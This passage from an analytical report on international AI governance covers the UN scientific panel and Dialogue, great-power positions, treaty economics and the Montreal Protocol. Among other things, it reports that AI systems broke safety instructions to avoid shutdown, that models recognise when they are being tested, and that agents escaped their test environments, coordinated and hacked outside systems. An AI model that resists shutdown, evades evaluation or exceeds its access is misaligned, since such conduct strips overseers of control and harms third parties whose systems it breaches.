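The European Union's AI Act is much stronger than UN agreements on AI because the EU has a parliament to pass laws and courts to enforce them, and the UN has neither. Even so, the EU decided in 2026 to delay the Act's rules on high-risk systems by sixteen months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

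### What the UN panel may do

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025, without a vote. Under resolution 79/325, published as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel has forty members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year it must produce one report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond. It can also publish shorter briefs, and its co-chairs can update the Assembly twice a year.

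To protect the panel's independence, the resolution required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, barred UN employees from serving, and allowed no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General chose the nominees after an open call, and the Assembly appointed all of them. More than 2,600 people applied, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States, China and Germany each have two members. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

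The panel and the Dialogue may not deal with military AI. Diplomats tightened this restriction during drafting. In June 2025, the second revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) only noted that the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind both bodies, concerned the non-military domain. By July, the fourth revision had limited all the activities of both bodies to that domain. Military and civilian AI are hard to separate, since a system that finds weaknesses in a company's software can also find them in an enemy's.

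The Assembly also told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources", at a time when the UN was cutting nearly a fifth of its posts. Governments, companies and foundations may give money if they publish their contributions. The panel therefore depends partly on donors and may have to assess products that some of them make.

### What the panel found

The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, describes the evidence dilemma discussed earlier and cites research showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

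AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that scientists cannot guarantee these agents will follow instructions, and that evidence is accumulating that some do not. In laboratory tests, some AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how they will behave later. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said in a press release from the UN (2026) that science cannot rule out "catastrophic harm" as AI becomes more capable.

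Governments can't easily check any of this themselves. According to the panel, their experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up.

The panel's figures show how concentrated AI development is, which helps explain why agreement is difficult. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15 per cent and everyone else had 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms developed 91 per cent of notable models. Because the United States and China dominate, a treaty on the most advanced AI could achieve a great deal with very few members, provided that both countries joined.

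The panel cites a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, but Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel infers that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking countries, so developing countries can fairly object that the evidence may not apply to them.

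The report gives the views of a "broad consensus" of the members, none of whom has to endorse every point. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This may protect the panel's reputation, but it leaves the choice of measures to governments that already disagree.

### The vote on the members

The Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a vote on the list of members. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, as recorded in the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only the United States and Paraguay opposed it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had links to a state-owned bank that might create a conflict of interest.

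The United States objected to the panel itself "as currently constituted". The appointments went ahead because the Assembly, unlike the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, can decide by majority. However, majority voting worked here partly because the decision required so little of the losing side. The United States does not have to give the panel any data or act on its reports, and two Americans sit on it anyway.

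Britain raised a more constructive concern, asking the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Governments that dislike a finding will look for flaws in how the panel reached it, so clear procedures would make its findings harder to dismiss.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over sixty ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The meeting's only formal product was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which came out in September without being negotiated or voted on.

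The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". The first is that AI offers large benefits if countries weigh them against the risks, and the second is that some countries lack the computing power, skills and data to share in those benefits. The third is that developers and governments must protect human rights, especially those of children, and the fourth is that no single government or company can govern AI alone. Few delegations would object to any of these statements, and none addresses how to test or restrain the most powerful systems.

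The four areas of convergence do not include "AI red lines", meaning uses of AI that everyone would treat as unacceptable. The Global South Alliance's written submission from April, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), had asked governments to agree on them. Guterres also named red lines as one of four priorities when he addressed the meeting, according to IISD.

Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means giving countries the computers, skills and institutions to use and regulate AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

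This does not necessarily mean that governments care less about safety. Most UN members are developing countries, so any ranking by governments will tend to reflect their needs. A country also cannot enforce a safety rule if it has nobody who can test an AI model, so part of capacity-building is safety work. But the two priorities compete for money, because a grant spent on a data centre does not teach a government how to evaluate AI models.

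The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, led by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because, under the resolution, they must hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". Views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Geneva summary quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Whatever the governments agree on will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, but it will not be a treaty.

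At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The panel's members have terms until February 2029, but the resolution provides for only one more Dialogue, a two-day meeting in New York. Both bodies face the problem of expiring mandates described earlier.

### Who gains from a binding rule?

States want different things from an AI agreement because they start from different positions. Suppose a treaty would limit the most powerful AI systems. A leading state would lose 4 units of economic and military advantage. A state with no such systems would lose 3, because companies would release fewer models that it could use. The treaty might also include access to computing power and training, from which the second state would gain 5 and the leading state would lose 2. The table shows each state's net gain, which depends on how much it values the extra safety.

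| Value of the extra safety to each state | Leading state, limits only | Leading state, limits and access | Other state, limits only | Other state, limits and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −4 | −1 | +4 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | +2 | +7 |
| 7 | +3 | +1 | +4 | +9 |

If the extra safety is worth only 2, neither version suits both states. If it is worth 5, both gain from the limits alone, but the second state has good reason to hold out for some access as well, as poorer countries are doing over vaccines. If it is worth 7, the leading state would accept the full package.

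The example unrealistically assumes that safety is worth the same to both states. A state should value the treaty only for the safety it adds to what the state can achieve alone. The United States hosts most of the leading developers and can regulate them by domestic law, so it needs a treaty mainly to restrain China and a few others. Kenya or Uruguay can do very little about those developers without a treaty. Even if Americans and Kenyans feared AI equally, their governments would value a treaty differently. Both would value it less without verification, since a rival could secretly break the limits.

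AI is also hard to govern by treaty because a few private companies make most of the decisions about how to train models, what safeguards to add and when to release them. A treaty would oblige states, which would then have to regulate companies they value for their taxes, jobs and military usefulness.

Access and safety can also conflict. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, a poorer country can run the model on its own computers, adapt it to local languages and keep sensitive data at home. The developer cannot cut off access later, but it also cannot prevent or detect a criminal removing the safeguards. A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would protect people everywhere while making some countries more dependent on foreign companies.

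### The American case

The American government argues that the UN is the wrong place to govern AI. At the February 2026 vote, its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and said it should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

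The United States prefers voluntary arrangements at home. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government up to thirty days' access to a powerful model before release. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. At the Geneva Dialogue, an American official spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

There is a serious argument for governing AI nationally rather than through the UN. The UN has few people who can evaluate an advanced model, some member governments would like to slow American companies for their own benefit, and a bad global rule would be hard to repeal. National officials who work directly with developers probably learn about new dangers sooner. However, national regulation offers little to people in other countries, who can be harmed by an American AI system but have no vote on American rules.

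Trump told the UN in September that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to keep its lead, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

### The Chinese case

China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. In September 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a statement calling for a governance framework and standards "that enjoy broad consensus", and for all countries to share in AI's benefits. When the Assembly appointed the panel, China's representative asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". In September 2026, Ambassador Fu Cong told the Security Council that some major powers wanted to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

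This position also suits China's interests. A country in second place loses less from limits on the leader, and developing countries that receive Chinese technology may support China in votes. China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries had signed the agreement to establish it by July 2026. Experts at a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western and few African countries had joined, and thought the organization was more about appearances than commitments. They added that China has helped other countries more by releasing open models than by diplomacy.

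The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on supply chains for computer chips, AI and rare minerals and has 24 signatories. Many signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American models, after the US government held up the release of one by Anthropic. Richer countries therefore also worry about being cut off.

### The developing countries' case

The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, wants "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee its members a fair part in deciding how the world governs AI. The panel's report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the major discussions. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a research body that serves developing countries, asked for money and measurable progress on commitments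 states have already made.

In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan, who worked on the Global Digital Compact negotiations, explained why some of these countries used to resist talking about safety. They asked, "Are you framing safety as a way to prevent access?" and compared the idea to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and bars the rest from acquiring them. The comparison is partly apt because a rule against building the most powerful AI would be easiest on countries that had already built it. But a poor country with weak cyber defences may also suffer most from a dangerous system, so it has its own reasons to want safety. Dwan thinks a consensus on the need to discuss safety is now emerging.

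Developing countries disagree on AI governance. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Mexico voted for it but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Paraguay voted against it. Zambia abstained because no one had secured funding for poorer countries to participate fully in the next Dialogue.

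Russia's draft called for wider access to AI and warned against a monopoly by a few companies and states. The European Union complained that the draft was an attempt to influence the 2027 review before governments had discussed the substance, and Canada said its own objections were mainly about procedure. The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December. The vote suggests that agreement at the UN has become harder to reach since the consensus of August 2025, although a text from Russia would have divided states in any case.

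Russia took a different position on autonomous weapons. In October, it voted with the United States, Belarus, Israel and North Korea against the resolution calling for talks on them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). A government can easily support global rules on civilian AI that mostly constrain American companies while opposing rules that would constrain its own army.

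### After the summer's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated with one another and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also entered a government database of health statistics. These incidents made loss of control, previously a laboratory finding, a diplomatic problem.

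The Security Council held a ministerial briefing on advanced AI on the same day. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, presiding, argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. But White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States could veto any binding decision by the Council.

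Two days later, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a separate AI dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The timing shows that American officials object to global governance more than to cooperation. Neither side gives up any advantage by having an incident channel, and it could prevent a serious mistake. Without one, if an AI agent escaped from an American company and entered a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials might assume that the US government had sent it.

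On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). It could still be useful if the auditors are independent and publish their findings, because a company that ignored them would have to explain itself to customers and investors.

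Guterres asked governments for something broader in November. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged them to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). In the call he issued at the end of the summit, he asked states only to "begin discussions" on one (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The next day he told the Security Council that governments needed common minimum standards for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

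Guterres's term will end before anyone could finish such a framework. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is critical for AI. A new Secretary-General could revive the idea or drop it, but could not make governments accept it.

President Emmanuel Macron of France went further in a video message to the same summit, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell their products. Eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders had signed the call. His proposal would give countries without leading developers some influence, because leading developers need customers abroad. It would work only if enough large markets took part, since a company could afford to leave a small one.

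### Have the incidents changed what states will accept?

The incidents have changed what governments talk about. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. Much of that increase would have happened anyway, because over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. The Security Council meeting is better evidence of the incidents' effect, because France called it specifically to discuss the kind of risks that had just materialised.

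Governments have accepted few limits on their freedom. Since July they have agreed to talk, to exchange information and to let companies make voluntary promises. The United States still objects to global governance, and it already favoured voluntary arrangements in June, before the Hugging Face attack. In November, governments still could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The US–China channel is the clearest change, but Trump and Xi announced it after a summit that also dealt with trade, so the incidents may not have been the main reason for it.

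On the scale used in the earlier example, the incidents may have raised the value that governments put on safety from 2 to 3. At that level, measures that require little sacrifice, such as an incident channel, become worthwhile, but limits that require a large sacrifice do not. The United States could also address the cause of the incidents at home, by asking American companies to improve their controls. An accident that began in China and damaged American hospitals might do more to convince Washington that it needed a treaty, although covid-19 killed millions of people and governments have still not agreed on how to share vaccines.

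It is also early, since only four months passed between the Hugging Face attack and the summit in Barbados. Even a government that had changed its mind would need longer to negotiate a binding agreement. The talks before the New York Dialogue will show more. If the United States and China were willing to tell other affected countries about incidents, as well as each other, they would accept a small obligation to states that have nothing comparable to offer in return.

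## Is short-termism the main cause, or do rivalry, money and secrecy explain more?

Day (2024), in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof' Our Global Governance System*, argues that people favour the present over the future, and that this short-termism tends to affect democracies most because elections and public opinion directly influence decisions. But he adds that a country may leave others to pay for protection that benefits everyone. Even a far-sighted government could do that. Other obstacles would also remain if every leader expected to hold office for thirty years.

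### Four rival explanations

Great powers may care about who gains more from an agreement as well as what they gain themselves. Suppose limits on AI would bring the United States a gain of 3 in safety and China a gain of 5. If each cared only about its own gain, both should accept. But if the United States counts each unit of China's extra gain as a loss of k, the agreement is worth 3 − 2k to it, which is negative when k is above 1.5. China could in principle even out the gains by transferring one unit, leaving each with 4, but governments can't easily transfer military advantage.

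Rivals also fear cheating. In the repeated game described earlier, patient states keep an agreement because a cheat is punished later. If cheating brings a permanent lead, that punishment never comes. The cheat gets T in every period, worth T / (1 − δ), which is more than R / (1 − δ) however patient the state is. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes the race for artificial general intelligence as a contest for an advantage that no rival could match. Nobody knows whether AI would bring such a lead, but a government that thinks it might has reason to refuse limits.

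If rivalry is the main obstacle, states should agree when the race becomes too expensive or stops mattering to them, whoever is in office. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, gives the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The great powers went on competing to build warships for four years after the First World War. They stopped when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more naval power. (A short-sighted government would also notice when it ran out of money, so the example does not exclude short-termism.)

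Disputes over who pays and who benefits can hold up an agreement that everyone wants. Suppose a country's contribution to disease surveillance costs it 5 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of ten countries, including itself. Each contribution yields 10 in total, but the contributor loses 4, even if the benefits arrive immediately. If this explains the delays, governments should divide according to what they would pay or receive, and settle when somebody offers compensation. The pandemic talks fit this explanation, since the Africa Group bargains over vaccines as a bloc even though it includes both long-serving rulers and governments facing close elections.

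If verification is the main difficulty, the same governments should accept binding rules where they can check compliance and hesitate where they can't. Nearly every state has accepted inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty, while the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention cannot agree on an inspection system. Short-termism is unlikely to explain that difference, but rivalry may explain some of it, because states negotiated the chemical treaty at the end of the Cold War, when relations between the great powers were unusually good.

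With AI, inspectors might need to see the secrets that give a country its lead. Chatham House says China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Leicht thinks the United States faces the same difficulty. He says researchers have made real progress in making verification technically possible, but doubts that governments this suspicious of one another would trust the results.

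The last explanation is that private firms control the technology. Chatham House argues that companies make the most important decisions about AI outside China's state-directed laboratories, and that governments lack the computers, experts and legal powers to check them. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while four American companies planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

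If companies decide the outcome, strict rules should pass when the leading companies expect to gain from them and fail when they expect to lose, however far ahead politicians plan. But companies may get their way because politicians want investment and jobs before the next election. In that case, short-termism partly explains the companies' influence.

### Do secure leaders cooperate more?

If short political horizons were the main obstacle, leaders who expect to stay in power for decades should make and keep more agreements. Researchers have mostly tested this indirectly, by comparing democracies with autocracies. Kiesow Cortez reviews this research in *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements* and finds no clear pattern.

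Neumayer found in 2002 that democracies make stronger environmental commitments, but researchers have found it much harder to show that they achieve better results. Mansfield and colleagues found democracies more likely to sign trade agreements, while Simmons found them less likely to comply with an important International Monetary Fund rule. Three of the security studies that Kiesow Cortez cites found democracies more cooperative, and one did not.

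In the most relevant study, Leeds and colleagues found in 2009 that a change of leader makes a military alliance more likely to end early, but only in non-democracies. They argue that democracies change leaders through an orderly process, so policy usually survives, whereas a new autocrat often changes it. A country can therefore be a reliable partner for decades even if none of its leaders lasts long.

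Comparing democracies with autocracies is a poor test of the effect of political horizons, because an autocrat may fear a coup next month, while a democratic leader's party may expect to govern for most of the next thirty years. A better study would compare secure and insecure leaders within each kind of government.

Governments whose leaders had long held power, or could expect to, have taken different positions on biological weapons control. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 under Leonid Brezhnev, who stayed in power until his death in 1982, but his government secretly expanded its weapons programme. When the present working group began in 2023, Vladimir Putin had led Russia for more than two decades and Ali Khamenei had led Iran for more than three. Their delegations have raised many of the objections in the talks. China's Xi Jinping, who faces no term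 limit as president, supports a binding protocol. George W. Bush's government rejected the previous proposed protocol six months into his first term, when he had perhaps seven and a half years left in office.

These leaders differ in much besides tenure, so their records can't prove that security in office makes no difference. But the records do make it hard to argue that such security is enough, since Brezhnev's government cheated even though he led the country for eighteen years.

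Patience may even make officials warier of signing. For *No False Promises* (2017), Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor surveyed 95 experienced members of the American policy elite, including former members of Congress and senior officials, about joining a trade agreement. In some versions, the United States had a 50 per cent chance of later breaking the agreement, and some versions included formal penalties. Respondents were much less willing to join when there was that risk of a breach, with or without penalties, and the more patient ones seemed especially reluctant.

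The result for patience is tentative, because Hafner-Burton and colleagues could measure patience but not randomly assign it. The result still makes sense, because a patient official gives more weight to the damage a broken promise will do later. If such officials ran every government, states might sign fewer treaties and keep more of those they signed.

### Do disasters produce agreements?

If short-termism is the main cause, agreement should come easily after a disaster, because prevention is then a present concern. Chatham House similarly argues that rapid progress on AI may be possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious, because a crisis forces quick decisions and weakens vetoes. It cites as precedents the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 and the financial crisis of 2008, after which governments made banks hold more capital.

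After Chernobyl, governments accepted the least burdensome duties first. Five months after the accident, they adopted two conventions, one on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and another on helping the countries affected. They did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it relies mainly on states reviewing one another's reports.

The pandemic talks went the same way. Covid-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl, and governments still postponed the annex on sharing vaccines.

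A biological attack also did not revive the biological weapons protocol. In autumn 2001, shortly after the United States rejected the draft, somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. That December, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. After the attack, the United States had even more biodefence work to protect from inspectors.

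Chatham House chose crises that led to new rules. A fair test would also count crises that did not, such as the anthrax attack, and rules that governments made without a crisis, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Chatham House concedes that crises have produced governance of some kind, but not reliably good governance. Day adds that after the 2008 crisis governments tended to restore the old financial system, including some of its worst features.

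A disaster seems to help most where the main obstacle is inattention, and less where governments already have clear but conflicting goals.

### The Montreal Protocol

If short-termism is the main problem, agreements with early, visible benefits should do best. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is among the most successful environmental treaties, yet most of its benefits come late. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that every dollar spent on ozone protection brings Americans $20 in health benefits over the period from 1990 to 2165, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *a(broad) perspective*.

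The treaty restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. According to a 1971 estimate, losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year.

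Sunstein (2007), an American legal scholar, reports that US consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before their government acted. He thinks they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and spray cans are easy to give up. The United States then banned most CFC sprays in 1978, at little cost. European governments thought the science too speculative to justify regulation, and listened to producers such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries. Early attempts at an international agreement failed.

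*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, called for regulation to be delayed two or three years while scientists studied the problem, and warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs. After the US ban, DuPont and other American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market while Europeans kept selling. By the early 1980s, scientists had reduced their forecast of ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes, which could not compete with CFCs on price.

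In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers disagreed about its cause, but the word "hole" alarmed people in a way that a gradual decline had not. Jehn (2026) credits the discovery with creating the urgency that led to the Montreal Protocol. This partly supports the crisis hypothesis, although the hole was a warning and not yet a disaster.

DuPont's own scientists concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would significantly damage the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tested. The company also expected strict American rules, which could again have restricted it but not its European competitors. International limits would bind those competitors too and create a market for substitutes. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer producers. In September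 1986 it came out in favour of international limits.

Its customers had little reason to resist. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute that cost ten times as much would raise the refrigerator's price by less than 4 per cent.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by about the end of the century. It also barred members from trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Barrett (2024) argues that this rule gave each country more reason to join as others did. An outsider would lose access to a third of the market if members accounted for that share, but to nearly all of it if they accounted for nine tenths.

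Developing countries received ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties also agreed to create a fund through which richer countries pay for poorer ones to switch chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, which fits the view that money had been their main obstacle.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can speed up the timetable for a chemical it already covers without asking every state to ratify the change, and they have done so six times. Amendments do need ratification, and the parties have adopted five, including to add chemicals. The treaty first required countries to halve CFCs and now requires them to phase CFCs out completely. Every country has joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2066.

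Jehn describes ozone protection as a free-rider problem, in which each country would like the others to stop producing CFCs while it continues. Sunstein argues that the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma, since it would gain from complying even if nobody else did. They can both be right, because countries produce different amounts. A country that produces a third of the world's CFCs removes a third of the problem by stopping, so it may benefit from acting alone. A country that produces a thousandth achieves almost nothing alone and has to be persuaded by trade rules or money.

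Sunstein uses the same reasoning to explain why the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change: officials expected the agreement to cost the country a great deal and bring it little benefit. Daniel Magraw, responding to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), a later version of the article, objected that the comparison plays down large differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. Sunstein's estimates of costs and benefits may well be wrong, but his explanation depends mainly on what governments believed at the time.

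He also notes that the Reagan administration's economic analysis used a fairly low discount rate, which gave considerable weight to Americans not yet born. The low rate was hardly needed to justify the treaty, because the benefits were twenty times the cost. Even a leader who gave those benefits a tenth of their full weight would have thought the treaty worthwhile.

The short-termism account therefore needs amending. Governments can accept delayed benefits if the early costs are low, the danger is easy to picture and powerful companies expect to profit. States also negotiated and ratified the WHO's tobacco treaty, the FCTC, even though its benefits were distant. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* lists the long wait for results among the general disadvantages of treaties.

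AI and biotechnology have no obvious equivalent of DuPont's CFC substitutes. Having its factory inspected does not allow a vaccine company to charge more. An AI developer might support strict international tests if it expected to pass them more cheaply than its rivals, and Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for such alliances of "the green and the greedy". But the rules would then partly serve to keep smaller companies out. The International Science Council also concedes that CFCs were an easier target than greenhouse gases. They were probably an easier target than AI too, because AI has many more uses.

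### What happens after states sign

A treaty can also fail after governments agree to it. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 that gave enough detail. The studies came from a search of about 24,000 records and covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

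Hoffman and colleagues found that trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments intended, but they found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Outside trade and finance, they linked better results only to enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, and not to systems for complaints, oversight or transparency.

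Short-termism could explain why trade is the exception, since exporters may benefit from a trade deal within months and can credit the government. But trade fits the verification and rivalry explanations equally well, because a country can see when its partner raises a tariff and raise its own in reply. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, which suggests that members had their own reasons to comply.

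The lack of a significant effect does not show that treaties do nothing. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that many treaties either failed or lacked enough rigorous research to show a benefit. The 53 treaties are a tiny, unrepresentative share of more than 250,000. The average effect of environmental treaties is also a poor guide to the best of them, such as the Montreal Protocol, which had trade restrictions that most lack. A treaty's effect is even harder to measure when success would mean that an epidemic never happens.

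Another problem is that governments choose which treaties to join. The UN's convention on children's rights was associated with more child labour, but Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit. Enforcement, in contrast, may look more effective than it is, because governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. Hafner-Burton and colleagues used an experiment partly because of this selection problem.

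The researchers combined these different outcomes by converting each result into a z-statistic, which measures how far it is from zero relative to its uncertainty. This makes results on child labour and migration comparable, but it mixes effect size with the amount of data. The same effect, measured in four times as many cases, would have a z-statistic about twice as large. The researchers also tested four design features. If none made any difference and the tests were independent, there would still be a 19 per cent chance that at least one appeared significant at the usual 5 per cent level. However, they had announced the comparison of enforcement mechanisms beforehand, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they did not simply search the results for something that worked.

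Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies found ratifying a treaty had much smaller effects than signing one, and entry into force had none. He thinks negotiating and signing may change behaviour by spreading norms among governments. If so, the rule that stops states from signing the Pandemic Agreement may do more harm than the later wait for sixty ratifications.

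### If the danger arrives within one term

Some AI risks may be too close for discounting the future to explain why governments don't act on them. A president at the start of a four-year term will probably still be in office in two years. If the president values next year's results at 95 per cent of this year's, they will give harm in two years about 90 per cent of its full weight. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems by July 2026, so that kind of harm was no longer a future one to discount.

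Many leaders may be failing to act because they doubt the danger. Leicht argues that governments disagree sharply about how important AI will be, and Chatham House says it remains a peripheral concern for many decision-makers. Short-termism could also explain the inaction if politicians discount the future even within a term, so that a fall in share prices this week matters more to them than an accident next year. But doubt seems at least as likely an explanation, because a president who ignored a serious danger expected next year would often have to take the blame for it.

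Another explanation is that treaties are slow. If a danger will be greatest in two years and a treaty would take five to have any effect, even a perfectly patient leader would look for something quicker, such as a domestic rule or an agreement with one rival. Governments' actions since July 2026 fit this pattern. They include an incident channel between the United States and China and a voluntary accord with American companies.

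Rapid change also disrupts negotiations already under way. Leicht cites the EU's AI Act, which started as a technical law on a minor subject. When AI became a major political issue, ministers and heads of government took over from the specialists and reopened their compromises, and the law almost failed. A worldwide treaty would take longer to negotiate and could go through several such shifts in political attention.

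### How the causes reinforce each other

Rivalry increases what a country immediately loses by being cautious. Suppose a country delays its most advanced AI system for three months of testing. It gives up an eighth of its lead if its nearest rival is two years behind, but all of it if the rival is three months behind.

Rivalry can also make a leader who is in no danger of losing office give less weight to the future. In the earlier example, a leader with a 60 per cent chance of staying in office gave the next four years slightly too little weight to keep the agreement. Suppose instead that the leader is secure but sees a 40 per cent chance that a rival will gain a large enough lead in that time to make the agreement worthless. That reduces the weight by the same amount, so this leader cheats too.

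The secure leader gives the future at least as much weight as the country's stated aims justify, so this is not short-termism in the strict sense, although both leaders look equally short-sighted from outside. The secure leader would decide differently if the risk of being overtaken were smaller, but not if the term of office were longer.

Rivalry also makes the other obstacles worse. Inspections become riskier when competitors are nearly level, because a rival that learns a few secrets may be able to catch up. Companies can argue more persuasively against regulation by saying it would let a foreign competitor win. According to Chatham House, middle-sized powers, worried about their access to the technology, have become much less keen on strict rules.

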